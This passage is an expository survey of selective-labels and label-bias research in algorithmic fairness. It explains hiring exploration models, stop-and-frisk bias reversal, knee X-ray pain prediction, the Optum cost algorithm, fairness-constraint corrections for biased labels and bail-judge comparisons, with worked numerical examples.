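The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. Suppose a company has interviewed 1,000 people, of whom 50 had an unusual background, and that this is the only characteristic in the model. Applicants with that background have a predicted chance of 10%, and everyone else has 20%. Li and colleagues' formula gives the unusual applicants a bonus of about 0.27 and the others about 0.01, so their scores are 0.37 and 0.21. After another 500 interviews with unusual applicants, the bonuses would be about 0.07 and 0.04. If the predictions hadn't changed, the unusual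 applicants would score 0.17 and the others 0.24, and the company would go back to choosing the others.

Both models started with data from 2016 and 2017, then chose as many people as the recruiters did from the nearly 40,000 applicants of 2018 and early 2019. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of those applicants.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Estimated share hired |
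|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploring model without race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | slightly under 27% |
| Supervised model with quotas | 19% | about 10% |

Both main models chose more women than the recruiters did. If quality is measured only by the share hired and diversity only by the Black and Hispanic share, using the supervised model means choosing between the two, while the exploring model does better than the recruiters on both. Li and colleagues conclude that the recruiters were not giving up quality for diversity, since they could have had more of each.

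Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model reduced the bonuses for Black and Hispanic applicants and raised them for Asian applicants. In the full model, being Asian was a common trait that lowered the bonus. Without that trait in the model, Asian applicants' less common education and work histories counted for more, and Asian applicants rose from 43% to 63% of those chosen.

The quotas required the supervised model's selections from each batch of 100 applications to match the make-up of the applicant pool, so it had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, even if a batch had several excellent ones or none. The exploring model could vary the number.

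The hiring figures for the models are estimates because of selective labels. Li and colleagues inferred the chances that applicants who were never interviewed would have been hired from the results of similar applicants who were. This would be misleading if recruiters had been choosing well using information missing from the data, as in the example where 40% of a group were strong. There are two reasons to doubt this. Recruiters at this company never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standard application data. The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and the people chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones.

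The benefits of learning are less certain, because Li and colleagues found no sign that either model learned during the 16 months they studied. The models could add a new result only when the company's own recruiters had also interviewed the applicant, which slowed learning. The larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants therefore shows the bonus's initial effect rather than what the model would choose after years of use, although the share did not fall over the period.

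To get some idea of the longer run, Li and colleagues ran a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until every one of them would have been hired. The exploring model detected the change much sooner than the supervised model, which selected few Black applicants and so got little data on them. When the researchers made a minority group weaker instead, the exploring model sharply reduced the number it selected, which a quota would not have done.

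The two studies seem to disagree about ordinary supervised models. The model in Cowgill's study brought in more unconventional candidates, while the one at the Fortune 500 company more than halved the Black and Hispanic share. Cowgill's theory allows for both results. He suggests that recruiters may be inconsistent enough about college subjects or grades for a model to correct their bias, but too consistent about race or gender for it to do so.

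The interviewers may have been biased too. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants to the Fortune 500 company but under 5% of those hired. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hiring depends on managers' discretion, so their results show whether a model improves decisions by the company's own standard. In an appendix, Cowgill considers what happens when graders undervalue the stronger type of candidate. If interviewers wrongly fail a third of the stronger candidates who deserve to pass, that type's recorded pass rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the same as for the weaker type. Interviewing more of them, whether by accident or on purpose, would then only produce more evidence that the two types are equally good.

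## New York stop-and-frisk data: how the choice of label decides whether prejudice is inherited

Cowgill's screening system learned from a label that mixed recruiters' decisions with interview results, whereas Li and colleagues used only the results of people recruiters had interviewed. Rambachan and Roth (*Bias In, Bias Out?*, 2020) show that the choice of label can determine whether prejudice in the data counts against a group or in its favour. Their main example is stop, question and frisk, a New York police program in which officers stopped people on the street and searched some of them for contraband. In 2013 a federal court ruled that officers had made such stops with racial animus (*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, 2018).

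### A lower bar for one group

Rambachan and Roth assume that an officer estimates the chance that a person is carrying contraband, and searches if it is high enough. The officer relies on facts that go into the record, such as age, place and time, and on unobservables, such as how the person is behaving. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, and each search costs c. A prejudiced officer also gets a satisfaction τ from searching a Black person. The officer therefore searches a white person if

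P(contraband) ≥ c

and a Black person if

P(contraband) ≥ c − τ.

Suppose that the records of some Black pedestrians look identical, but half of these people have a risk of 0.6 and half have a risk of 0.2. Officers can tell the halves apart from behaviour that the data leave out. With c at 0.5, fair officers search only the riskier half. Prejudiced officers with τ at 0.3 search anyone whose risk is at least 0.2, which means everyone. A model built from the records gives all these pedestrians the same score, but that score depends on the label:

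| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Score, fair officers | Score, prejudiced officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | People searched | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A search | Everyone | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A search that finds contraband | Everyone | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.4 |

As the officers become more prejudiced, the outcome model rates Black pedestrians as less risky, which is called *bias reversal*. The decision model and the model with the combined label rate them as more risky, which is called *bias inheritance*.

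The proof works for any mix of risks. Suppose officers lower the risk threshold for searching people whose records look the same. Everyone they add has a lower risk than everyone they were already searching, so the average risk among people searched falls. The share of people searched rises. The share both searched and found with contraband also rises, because extra searches add finds and never remove any. If nobody's risk lies between the old and new thresholds, all three scores stay the same. White people's scores don't change, because their threshold hasn't moved.

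Prejudice raises the threshold for being hired, whereas it lowers the threshold in stop-and-frisk. Suppose half of a group of applicants each have a 0.6 probability of succeeding in the job and the other half 0.2. Lenient recruiters hire them all, and prejudiced ones hire only the stronger half. As prejudice grows, the outcome model's score for the group rises from 0.4 to 0.6, again in the group's favour. The decision model's score falls from 1.0 to 0.5, and the combined label's falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

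The combined label is also common in medicine. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes data that count untested patients as healthy. When doctors test one group less often, a model trained on such data can underestimate that group's risk, and patients with low risk scores may receive less care.

### Undoing searches on a computer

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with New York records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people, because the records show whether those searches found anything. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", as the unobservable. The simulation then had four steps:

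1. Split the searches at random into two parts. On one part, fit a logistic regression that predicts contraband from everything in the record, including the stated reason.
2. Use it to estimate the risk of each person in the other part. Choose one bar for Black people and another for white people, and pretend that nobody below their bar was searched.
3. Hide the stated reasons and fit the three models to what is left.
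4. Repeat with different bars. Half of the people always count as searched, but the Black share of those searches varies from 80% to 95%.

The researchers then counted how many Black people each model placed in the riskier half. As the gap between the bars widened, the number fell for the outcome model and rose for the other two, as the theory predicts.

This shows that the result holds with real records and an ordinary statistical model. It is weaker evidence about real prejudice, because the researchers simulated the prejudice with the same kind of threshold that the theory assumes. The records also covered only people whom real officers had chosen to search, so any prejudice in those choices was present in every version of the data.

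### A favourable score can be a wrong score

The true average risk of the Black pedestrians in the example is 0.4. The outcome model estimates this correctly when it is trained on prejudiced officers' records, because those officers search everyone and no outcomes are missing. When it is trained on fair officers' records, its estimate is 0.6, which is too high. In hiring the pattern is reversed, and the score of 0.6 that the model learns from prejudiced recruiters is an overestimate. Rambachan and Roth therefore distinguish between a score that favours a group and one that is statistically unbiased.

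The outcome model can also compare groups incorrectly. Suppose white pedestrians have the same mix of risks as Black pedestrians, but the prejudiced officers treat white pedestrians fairly. The model gives white pedestrians a score of 0.6 and Black pedestrians 0.4, despite their identical risks. A department that searched everyone with a score of at least 0.5 would search all the white pedestrians and none of the Black ones.

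Rambachan and Roth argue that if a rule learned from prejudiced officers is unfair to Black people, one learned from fair officers would be even more unfair, because it would search more Black people and the same white people. This example doesn't meet that condition, because the rule learned from prejudiced officers isn't unfair to Black people. The rule learned from fair officers searches everyone in both groups, which is too harsh but equal.

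Bias reversal also does not mean that a model treats the group well overall. Dobbie, Arnold and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimated that two models for New York bail decisions discriminated against Black defendants, even though neither was trained on data about race.

### When the reversal disappears

Bias reversal depends on selective labels. If the police learned who was carrying contraband without searching anyone, their prejudice could not change the outcome data. Bias reversal also depends on unobservables. If the records showed which half each pedestrian belonged to, the outcome model would score the riskier half at 0.6 whether or not the officers were prejudiced. Prejudiced officers would only add records of the other half, which the model would correctly score at 0.2.

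The outcomes must also be free of prejudice. If the prejudiced officers planted contraband on a third of the people who had none, the recorded rate would rise from 0.4 back to 0.6 and completely hide the reversal.

Random error in the officers' judgment weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the outcome model's score falls from 0.56 to 0.46 instead of from 0.6 to 0.4. Rambachan and Roth prove that the direction of the effect stays the same for bell-curve errors and many other kinds, as long as the errors are unrelated to the person's behaviour and true risk.

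Leaving race out of the model can change the result. If nothing else in the data distinguishes the two groups of pedestrians, and they are the same size, everyone gets a score of 0.47. If other facts, such as the neighbourhood, reveal race perfectly, the model works as if it had race. If they reveal race only partly, the gap can widen or narrow. Suppose the extra searches of Black people happen mostly in a white neighbourhood. Those searches lower the score of everyone there, and most of the people who benefit are white. Rambachan and Roth conclude that using race may sometimes reduce discrimination.

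A prejudiced officer might instead hold a false stereotype, or find it harder to judge people from one group, and Rambachan and Roth accept that this could lead to different results. There is some evidence for the lower bar, however. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, used New York stops from 2008 to 2012 to estimate how much suspicion officers needed before stopping someone, and found that they needed more to stop white people. But the method assumes that officers use such a bar, and the estimates cover stops, not the searches that sometimes follow.

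*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) also defines discrimination as applying a different bar to each group. Economists often look for it by comparing how often searches succeed. In the example, 40% of searches of Black pedestrians succeed, compared with 60% for white pedestrians, which suggests a lower bar for searching Black people. The outcome model turns the same low success rate into a low risk score.

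A low success rate isn't proof of prejudice. If half of one group had a risk of 0.9, half of another had a risk of 0.6, and everyone else had a risk of 0.2, applying the same search threshold of 0.5 to both groups would produce success rates of 90% and 60%. Gaebler and Goel prove that a group faces a lower threshold if officers search its members more often and those searches succeed less often, provided that the group's share of the people at each risk level steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. They applied this test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

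### Why noisy recruiters can still be corrected

Cowgill uses the combined label, which inherits bias, yet a model trained on it can correct recruiters who are inconsistent enough. These results are compatible because Rambachan and Roth compare models that learned from more and less prejudiced people, while Cowgill compares a model with the people it learned from.

Both effects appear in his earlier example of two candidates. If recruiters grow more prejudiced and choose the stronger candidate in 45% of decisions instead of 50%, the stronger type's score falls and the weaker type's rises. The model therefore inherits some of the extra prejudice, but it still picks the stronger candidate every time.

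An outcome model would show no reversal here, because Cowgill's recruiters know nothing useful that is missing from the data.

A model that reverses bias can also be worse than the people it learned from. In the stop-and-frisk example, the fair officers searched half of the pedestrians and found contraband on 60% of those they searched. The outcome model built from their records gives everyone a score of 0.6. With a search threshold of 0.5, it would search everyone and find contraband on only 40% of them.

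### Which model makes more money

Employers care about more than which way a model leans. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, asks whether a company screening a disadvantaged group would earn more with an outcome model or a decision model, if both learned from another person's prejudiced decisions. The company gains v from each qualified person it hires and loses w from each unqualified one. It treats the score as the probability that an applicant is qualified, and hires if

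score > w/(v + w).

In Jin's simulations v is 5 and w is 6, so the bar is about 0.55. Applied to the earlier hiring example, this gives:

| Past recruiters | Outcome model | Decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient, hired everyone | Score 0.4, hires nobody, profit 0 | Score 1.0, hires everyone, loses 1.6 per applicant |
| Prejudiced, hired the stronger half | Score 0.6, hires everyone, loses 1.6 per applicant | Score 0.5, hires nobody, profit 0 |

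The outcome model does better with the lenient recruiters' data, and the decision model does better with the prejudiced recruiters' data. Jin proves that, under certain conditions, there is exactly one level of prejudice at which the two models are equally profitable. The outcome model is more profitable below that level, and the decision model is more profitable above it. The conditions include that hiring everyone would lose money, and that applicants whom only the outcome model would hire at high levels of prejudice are not too likely to be qualified. Jin's simulations with 1,000 past applicants and 5,000 new ones showed a single crossing point for all three continuous distributions tested.

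This happens because prejudice makes the outcome model too optimistic. In the extreme case, past recruiters hired only the few people from a group who had outstanding interviews, and nearly all of them did well. The outcome model then gives everyone in the group a score near 1, and the company hires them all. The decision model gives them scores near 0, so the company hires none of them and loses nothing.

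The decision model's higher profit can therefore come from shutting out the whole group, including its qualified members, rather than from better judgment. Jin's scale also starts with recruiters who favour the group so strongly that they hire everyone, and the theorem doesn't establish on which side of the crossing point an unprejudiced recruiter would be.

### A fairness adjustment that repeats the prejudice

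A company might try to fix this by adjusting its model until a fairness measure shows no gap. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that this can fail if the company measures the gap only on people whom prejudiced staff selected. They call the unfairness that remains among all applicants *residual unfairness*.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 good payers, 50 with strong applications and 50 with weak ones. Past loan officers approved all 100 from group A, but from group B only the 50 strong applicants and 10 of the weak ones. A new model approves every strong application and no weak ones, so it accepts half of the good payers in both groups. But the lender can check it only on past borrowers:

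| Share of good payers approved | Past borrowers, A | Past borrowers, B | All applicants, A | All applicants, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| After adjustment | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

The model seems to favour group B, because most of the group's weaker good payers never got a loan and so are missing from the files. To equalize the rates, the lender makes the model refuse 40% of the strong applicants from group B. This turns an equal policy into one that disadvantages the group the officers had already treated badly. Raising group A's rate to 83% instead would also be unequal, because it would leave group B at 50%.

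Kallus and Zhou attribute this to a difference in the "benefit of the doubt", which the officers gave to weak applicants from group A but rarely to those from group B. In Kallus and Zhou's simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, adjusting the model on past borrowers always set a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group than adjusting it on all applicants.

Unlike bias reversal, this problem can arise without unobservables. Even when the score is right for every applicant, the fairness measure will be wrong if it is calculated from an unrepresentative group.

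The same assumption makes a remedy possible. If the lender has kept the refused applications, it can give more weight to approved people who resemble the refused ones. In the example, officers approved one in five of the weak good payers from group B, so each of the 10 in the files should count five times. This restores the true mix of 50 strong and 50 weak. Weighting fails if the officers approved nobody of a certain kind, because there is no record to weight. It can also fail if they chose the 10 for reasons missing from the data, as in Rambachan and Roth's model.

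Kallus and Zhou also applied their analysis to New York stops. They built a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that, among the people stopped, it would wrongly target the same share of innocent people in every group. That share was 11% when they adjusted for equal opportunity and 14% when they adjusted for equalized odds. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct:

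| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, equal opportunity | Innocent people wrongly targeted, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 15% |
| Black | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% |
| Other | 16% | 17% |
| White Hispanic | 20% | 22% |

This doesn't contradict bias reversal, which concerns how scores change as prejudice grows, not whether one group ends up better off. The city-wide figures are rough because Kallus and Zhou had to assume that people stopped in a precinct resemble other residents of the same race there. Their data included officers' reasons for suspicion, and most residents have given officers no such reason.

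Measuring fairness only among the people a model itself accepts is worse still. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that the equal opportunity gap is then always zero, because the model has accepted every one of them. Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions helps only if the predictions are good. For the difference between two groups in the share of people who would repay, they show that

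measured gap = true gap + r_B × e_B − r_A × e_A,

where the gap is group B's share minus group A's, r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and e is the average overestimate for the people refused. If the predictions are 10 percentage points too high in both groups, but the lender refuses 60% of group B and 20% of group A, the measured gap is off by 4 points. The same error does more damage in group B because the lender has to guess more of its outcomes.

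Better evidence about the missing outcomes can make an algorithm both fairer and more accurate. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used the nearly random assignment of New York bail judges to correct for the gaps. The resulting algorithms eliminated the measured discrimination and predicted misconduct more accurately.

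## Knee X-rays: when the expert's grade is treated as the truth

Filling in missing outcomes helps only if the recorded outcomes are right. In medicine, the ground truth is often another doctor's opinion.

Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually breaks down, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. They look at an X-ray for signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. A grade of 2 or more counts as osteoarthritis. The scale was developed in the 1950s from research on white British patients.

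Emma Pierson, David Cutler and three colleagues asked in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 whether the scale misses damage that causes pain. They used X-rays of 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each knee had a pain score from 0 to 100, based on a questionnaire, where lower is worse. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on average. Their X-rays also looked worse, with 56% of their knees graded 2 or higher, compared with 46% of all knees.

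To see how much of the pain gap the grades could account for, the researchers fitted

pain score = a + b × severity + d × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0).

Here d is the difference in pain between Black patients and other patients with equally severe knee damage. With the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity, d was still 9.7 points. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, was making the pain worse, or the grade did not capture something inside it. Which explanation is right affects treatment, because surgery can help only with a problem in the knee.

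### A score trained on patients' pain

Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the X-ray, so it still learned something from the experts. After training, it predicted pain from the X-ray alone.

| Gap in pain score | Unadjusted | Adjusted for radiologists' grade | Adjusted for the network's score |
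|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% less) | 6.1 (43% less) |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% less) | 2.9 (32% less) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% less) | 3.7 (30% less) |

The network was still poor at predicting any one person's pain. It accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

When the researchers sorted the network's scores into five levels, each with as many knees as the corresponding grade, the levels matched the grades for only 49% of knees. They also trained a similar network to predict the grades, and its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in them. As at St George's, a test of agreement with the human grades would have favoured the network trained to reproduce them.

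The choice of training patients mattered as well as the choice of label. A network trained without any Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while networks trained on diverse samples of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much.

### Objections to reported pain

A pain score is also a human judgment, and two people with identical knees may give different scores. But the network's only input is the X-ray, so it can't learn differences that leave no trace there. Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, draw a stronger conclusion from the study: if the image predicts the pain, the pain is in the knee rather than in the head.

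That doesn't quite follow, because an X-ray may also reveal traits of the patient, such as race. A network that recognised race could predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any damage, and the adjusted gap would still shrink. Pierson and colleagues found that the score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and that it outperformed the grade within each group. The network was therefore doing more than recognising groups, but these checks don't show how much of the 43% comes from damage to the knee. The researchers could not say which features the network used.

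A patient can also be in pain without needing an operation. If hospitals replaced the grade with the network's score when choosing patients for knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody knows whether these patients would benefit. Relief after surgery would be a better target for that decision, but it would be a selective label, observed only for patients who had the operation.

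Good pain data are also harder to find than radiologists' reports. In the hospital records used for the *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024), staff sometimes recorded the location of the pain only as "leg".

Pierson and colleagues said other researchers needed to test their findings on independent populations. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a later review, gives reasons for caution about their dataset. About 79% of the participants were white, and the X-rays followed research protocols that ordinary clinics don't use. The models it covers predict how the disease will progress, not pain, but they consistently did worse on independent data.

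Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018) had already suggested that standard grading leaves something out. In *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, they proposed that X-rays seem only weakly related to knee pain because researchers were not measuring the most relevant features.

### When spending stood in for illness

Using a measured outcome instead of an expert's opinion doesn't guarantee a fair label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that hospitals used to select patients with complex illnesses for extra care. The software had no data on race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, which seemed reasonable because sicker people usually have higher costs.

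At the hospital the researchers studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

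The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients faced more barriers to getting care, trusted the health system less, or got different treatment from doctors. Medical spending is an outcome, but it also depends on many human decisions about whom to treat.

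The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in their label:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that judged the models by how well they found expensive patients would choose the first, which selects the fewest Black patients. The illness count is also imperfect, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. But blood tests and blood pressure readings supported it, showing that Black patients had more severe diabetes and hypertension at the same risk score.

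Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, the company behind the software, called the conclusions "misleading" because hospitals consider much more than cost when they choose patients. Doctors at this hospital did see other information, but it made little difference to the share of Black patients chosen. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

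The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758.

### Using a fairness constraint to undo false labels

Both teams had a second measure to compare with the suspect one. A company that has only one set of labels can instead assume how prejudice distorted them and try to reverse the distortion. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, show when a fairness constraint can do this. In the simplest case of false labels, they assume that:

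- the labels for group A are correct
- each truly good case in group B has the same chance, ν, of a false "bad" label
- the best possible classifier approves the same share of each group and has the same error rate, η, in both, with its errors spread evenly.

Suppose a bank trains a model on its branch managers' "good customer" flags. It has records of 300 borrowers from group A and 100 from group B. Half of each group had strong applications. In both groups, 80% of borrowers with strong applications repaid, as did 20% of those with weak ones. The managers flagged every good payer in group A, but only a random half of those in group B:

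| Group B | Borrowers | Repaid | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong application | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Weak application | 50 | 10 | 5 |

Most people in group B have no flag, even among those with strong applications, so a model that tries only to match the flags will refuse the whole group. Blum and Stangl's remedy is to require equal opportunity, measured on the biased labels. The model must approve the same share of flagged people in both groups:

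| Whom the model approves | Flagged people approved, A and B | Errors against the flags | Errors against repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants in A, nobody in B | 80% and 0% | 85 | 110 |
| Strong applicants in both groups | 80% and 80% | 95 | 80 |
| Nobody | 0% and 0% | 175 | 200 |
| Everyone | 100% and 100% | 225 | 200 |

The constraint rules out the first policy. Of the rest, approving strong applicants in both groups best matches the flags and is also the most accurate policy when judged by repayment. This works because the managers withheld flags at random, so strong applicants still make up 80% of the flagged people in group B, as they do in group A.

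Group A's correct labels also have to outweigh group B's false ones. If r is group B's share of the data, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

In the example, r is 0.25, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.5, which gives 0.40. If the groups were the same size and the managers withheld 90% of group B's flags, the result would be −0.12, and the constrained model would refuse everyone in both groups.

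The choice of constraint matters too. Equalized odds would also require equal approval rates among people without flags. The best policy approves 20% of them in group A but 40% in group B, because many of those in group B are good payers whose flags the managers withheld, so equalized odds rules it out. Superhuman fairness includes equalized odds among its measures, so labels like these would make the best classifier look unfair.

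Blum and Stangl say demographic parity fails with false labels as well. It would work in this example, because a missing flag doesn't change who has a strong application. It can fail when good payers from group B are missing from the files altogether.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, under certain conditions on the bias. The extended result still requires the most accurate classifier to be fair on the true data.

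### Giving some labels more weight

The bank could also correct the imbalance directly by counting each flagged borrower in group B three times. Group A has 150 borrowers with flags and 150 without, while group B has 25 with and 75 without, so this makes the ratios equal. Among group B's strong applicants, the weighted count is then 60 with flags to 30 without, so the model approves them. Among its weak applicants, the count is 15 to 45, so the model rejects them.

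Reweighting can fail when two errors cancel out, as in an example from Blum and Stangl, applied here to 120 borrowers in group B. A quarter of each group are good payers, and they can be identified perfectly from their applications. Two-thirds of group B's 90 bad payers are missing from the files, and managers withhold the flag from half of its 30 good payers. The files then contain 60 people, 15 of them flagged. That is exactly a quarter, so the weights stay the same. But only half of the good payers have a flag, and with slightly more false labels the model would refuse them all. The equal opportunity constraint still works here if group A is large enough.

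Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume a different kind of error. Their labeller tries to be accurate but is biased, perhaps without knowing it, so the recorded labels are as close to the truth as that amount of bias allows. For one disadvantaged group, their algorithm in effect assumes that

true odds = recorded odds × e^λ,

where the odds are the chance of a good label divided by the chance of a bad one, and λ is the same for everyone in the group. The algorithm finds λ by trial and error:

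1. Train a classifier with equal weights on all the records.
2. Compare the group's approval rate with the overall rate.
3. If the group's rate is too low, raise λ. Give the group's good labels a weight of e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and its bad labels a weight of 1/(1 + e^λ).
4. Train the classifier again, and repeat from step 2.

If e^λ is 3, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A person with a recorded chance of 25% has odds of 1 to 3, which the weights correct to 1 to 1, or 50%. The labels don't change, which Jiang and Nachum see as a legal advantage because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

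The correction is less accurate if the errors follow Blum and Stangl's pattern. In the bank example, withholding half the flags cuts the recorded chance from 80% to 40% for strong applicants in group B, and from 20% to 10% for weak ones. No single multiplier on the odds restores both figures. Multiplying the odds by about 3.7 brings the group's average back to 50%, but gives strong applicants 71% and weak ones 29%. A bank that lends to anyone above 50% would still make the right decisions, but one that requires 75% would approve strong applicants from group A and refuse equally strong ones from group B.

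Jiang and Nachum tested their reweighting method on images of handwritten digits, where they knew the right answers. They picked 20% of the training images at random and labelled them all as "2". Ordinary training on these labels reached 88.2% accuracy, reweighting reached 96.2%, and training on the correct labels reached 97.9%. But they had told the algorithm that 10% of the digits should be twos, and a lender has no such figure for good payers.

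Results on data about people are harder to interpret. In a dataset used to predict which communities had high crime rates, reweighting for demographic parity cut measured unfairness from 0.42 to 0.01 but raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%. Jiang and Nachum counted errors against the recorded labels, so the increase could mean that the model got worse or that the labels were wrong. The same doubt applies to the COMPAS data, where recorded reoffending depends partly on whom the police arrest.

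### One file, two explanations

The bank's files would look the same if the managers had been honest and only 25 of the 100 borrowers in group B had repaid. Errors measured against the flags would then be the real errors, and the fairness constraint would raise their number from 85 to 95. The bank would lend to 50 more people, 30 of whom would default. The bank could not tell which explanation is right by collecting more records of the same kind.

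Blum and Stangl's correction assumes that the two groups are equally good, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic in some settings. In both medical studies, assuming that Black and white patients were equally healthy would have been wrong, and a correction based on that assumption would have hidden real illness. Black patients had worse knees even by the radiologists' grades, and in the spending study they averaged 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for white patients.

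False labels may not be random either. Suppose the managers withheld flags only from good payers with strong applications, 25 of the 40 in group B. The best policy, approving strong applicants in both groups, would then cover 80% of flagged people in group A but only 60% in group B, so the constraint would rule it out. The way to meet the constraint that adds the fewest errors is to also approve half of group B's weak applicants, though only 5 of those 25 people would repay. The model would then make 95 errors against repayment, compared with 110 without the constraint and 80 under the best policy.

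The bank could test its assumption by checking the repayment records of a random sample of unflagged borrowers from group B. If the managers were honest, none of these borrowers repaid, but if the managers withheld half the flags, a third did, or about seven in a sample of 20. A larger sample would also show whether the managers withheld flags at random or mainly from strong applicants.

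## Bail judges: testing the human benchmark with randomly assigned cases

The bank could check its managers because it had repayment records for every borrower. A court has no such records for the defendants it jails, because nobody learns whether they would have come back. But New York City has many bail judges, and a rota largely decides which judge hears which case, so judges who work the same shifts in the same courtroom see similar defendants. When one judge releases the kind of defendant another would jail, researchers can see whether that defendant comes back.

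*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and three colleagues, used 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges in the city are asked to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court, so the researchers knew what the judges were supposed to predict. They trained a model to predict the same risk from the records of released defendants.

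Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. This finding uses only observed outcomes. The main estimates come from a simulation in which the model decides every case, so they require guesses about missing outcomes. With as many people in jail as before, the model would have cut failures to appear by 24.7%. With as many failures to appear as before, it would have jailed 41.9% fewer people. Requiring equal release rates for all racial groups lowered the 24.7% reduction only slightly, to about 23%.

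The simulation had to assign outcomes to people the judges had jailed, so it used the records of similar people who had been released. As with lending, this goes wrong if the judges saw something the records leave out.

### Borrowing a lenient judge's decisions

The *contraction* method, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, avoids most of this guesswork. It starts with the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and removes those the machine considers riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Suppose each judge hears 100 similar cases:

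| Who decides | Released | Fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 75 | 13 |
| Lenient judge, then the machine jails 15 more | 75 | 9 |

The strict judge and the machine both jail 15 more people than the lenient judge does. The strict judge's choices prevent 5 failures, while the machine's prevent 9. The method works only if the judges have similar cases and differ in leniency. It can't test a machine that would release more people than the most lenient judge does, and it needs that judge to have heard many cases.

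The last row also includes the lenient judge's own 10 detentions, which the machine might not have chosen. Suppose it would have released 6 of those people and jailed 6 others instead. If the lenient judge had noticed something in the courtroom showing that the first 6 were certain to disappear, the machine working alone could have as many as 15 failures, more than the strict judge. The comparison is therefore most reliable when the machine would also have detained most of the people the lenient judge detained.

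### Decisions that no consistent aim can explain

A judge who jails people a machine would release may have better information or different priorities. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2021) looks for decisions that neither reason can explain. He uses the same New York records but examines each judge separately.

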